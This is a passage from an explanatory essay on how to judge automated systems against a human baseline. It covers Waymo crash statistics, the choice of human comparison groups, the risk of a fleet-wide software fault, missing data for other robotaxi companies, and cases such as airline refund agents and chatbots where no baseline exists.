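The point about braking seems weak. Waymo says such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly an eighth of the total. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% below that of all human-driven cars and 90% below that of recent models. Old cars therefore explain little of the difference, although Waymo had an interest in the result.

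A better objection is that the human average includes distracted and drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a system safe, because the human average reflects how people actually drive, not how well they could. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

Critics in New York propose comparing robotaxis with professional drivers, since those are the drivers robotaxis would replace first. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* claims that the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars are 14 times safer than its average driver. According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, the report behind this claim put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times the rate for the city's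 taxis and ride-hailing cars.

That result is far from settled. The report's researchers mention discrepancies in the city's data, and Miller (2026), in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding outright. The report also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with taxi driving in New York, where streets and speeds are different. If Waymo has had only about three serious crashes, chance could easily produce a ratio of 1.5. Critics are right that robotaxis would replace professional drivers first, but Waymo says there is no public data on those drivers' crashes and miles across a wide range of crash types.

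The choice of streets can affect the human crash rate as much as the choice of drivers. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than people in Waymo's comparison and 76% fewer in the other.

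An average also leaves out the risk of a shared fault. People make most of their driving mistakes independently, but one bad software release can affect nearly all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars, as the school-bus fault did. Waymo's figures combine all its past releases, so they can't rule out a rare fault in the next one. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the related criticism in the Infobae article that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures.

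### Where no human baseline exists

Other driverless car companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but without the mileage they couldn't calculate a rate for either company. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the current system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

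Outside driving, a company can sometimes measure the human error rate itself. The airline could take 2,000 past refund decisions by staff, remove the names, and have experts mark them together with 2,000 decisions by the agent. It has to do this before the agent takes over completely, because afterwards staff will make no new decisions to mark.

For many other uses, nobody knows what would have happened without the system. A person in distress who talks to ChatGPT at night might otherwise have called a helpline, talked to a friend or talked to no one, and these have very different risks. The alternative is also unknown for invented citations in court. More than half of the US decisions in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves. Without AI, some of them might have written a better brief, some might have written a worse one, and some might not have gone to court.
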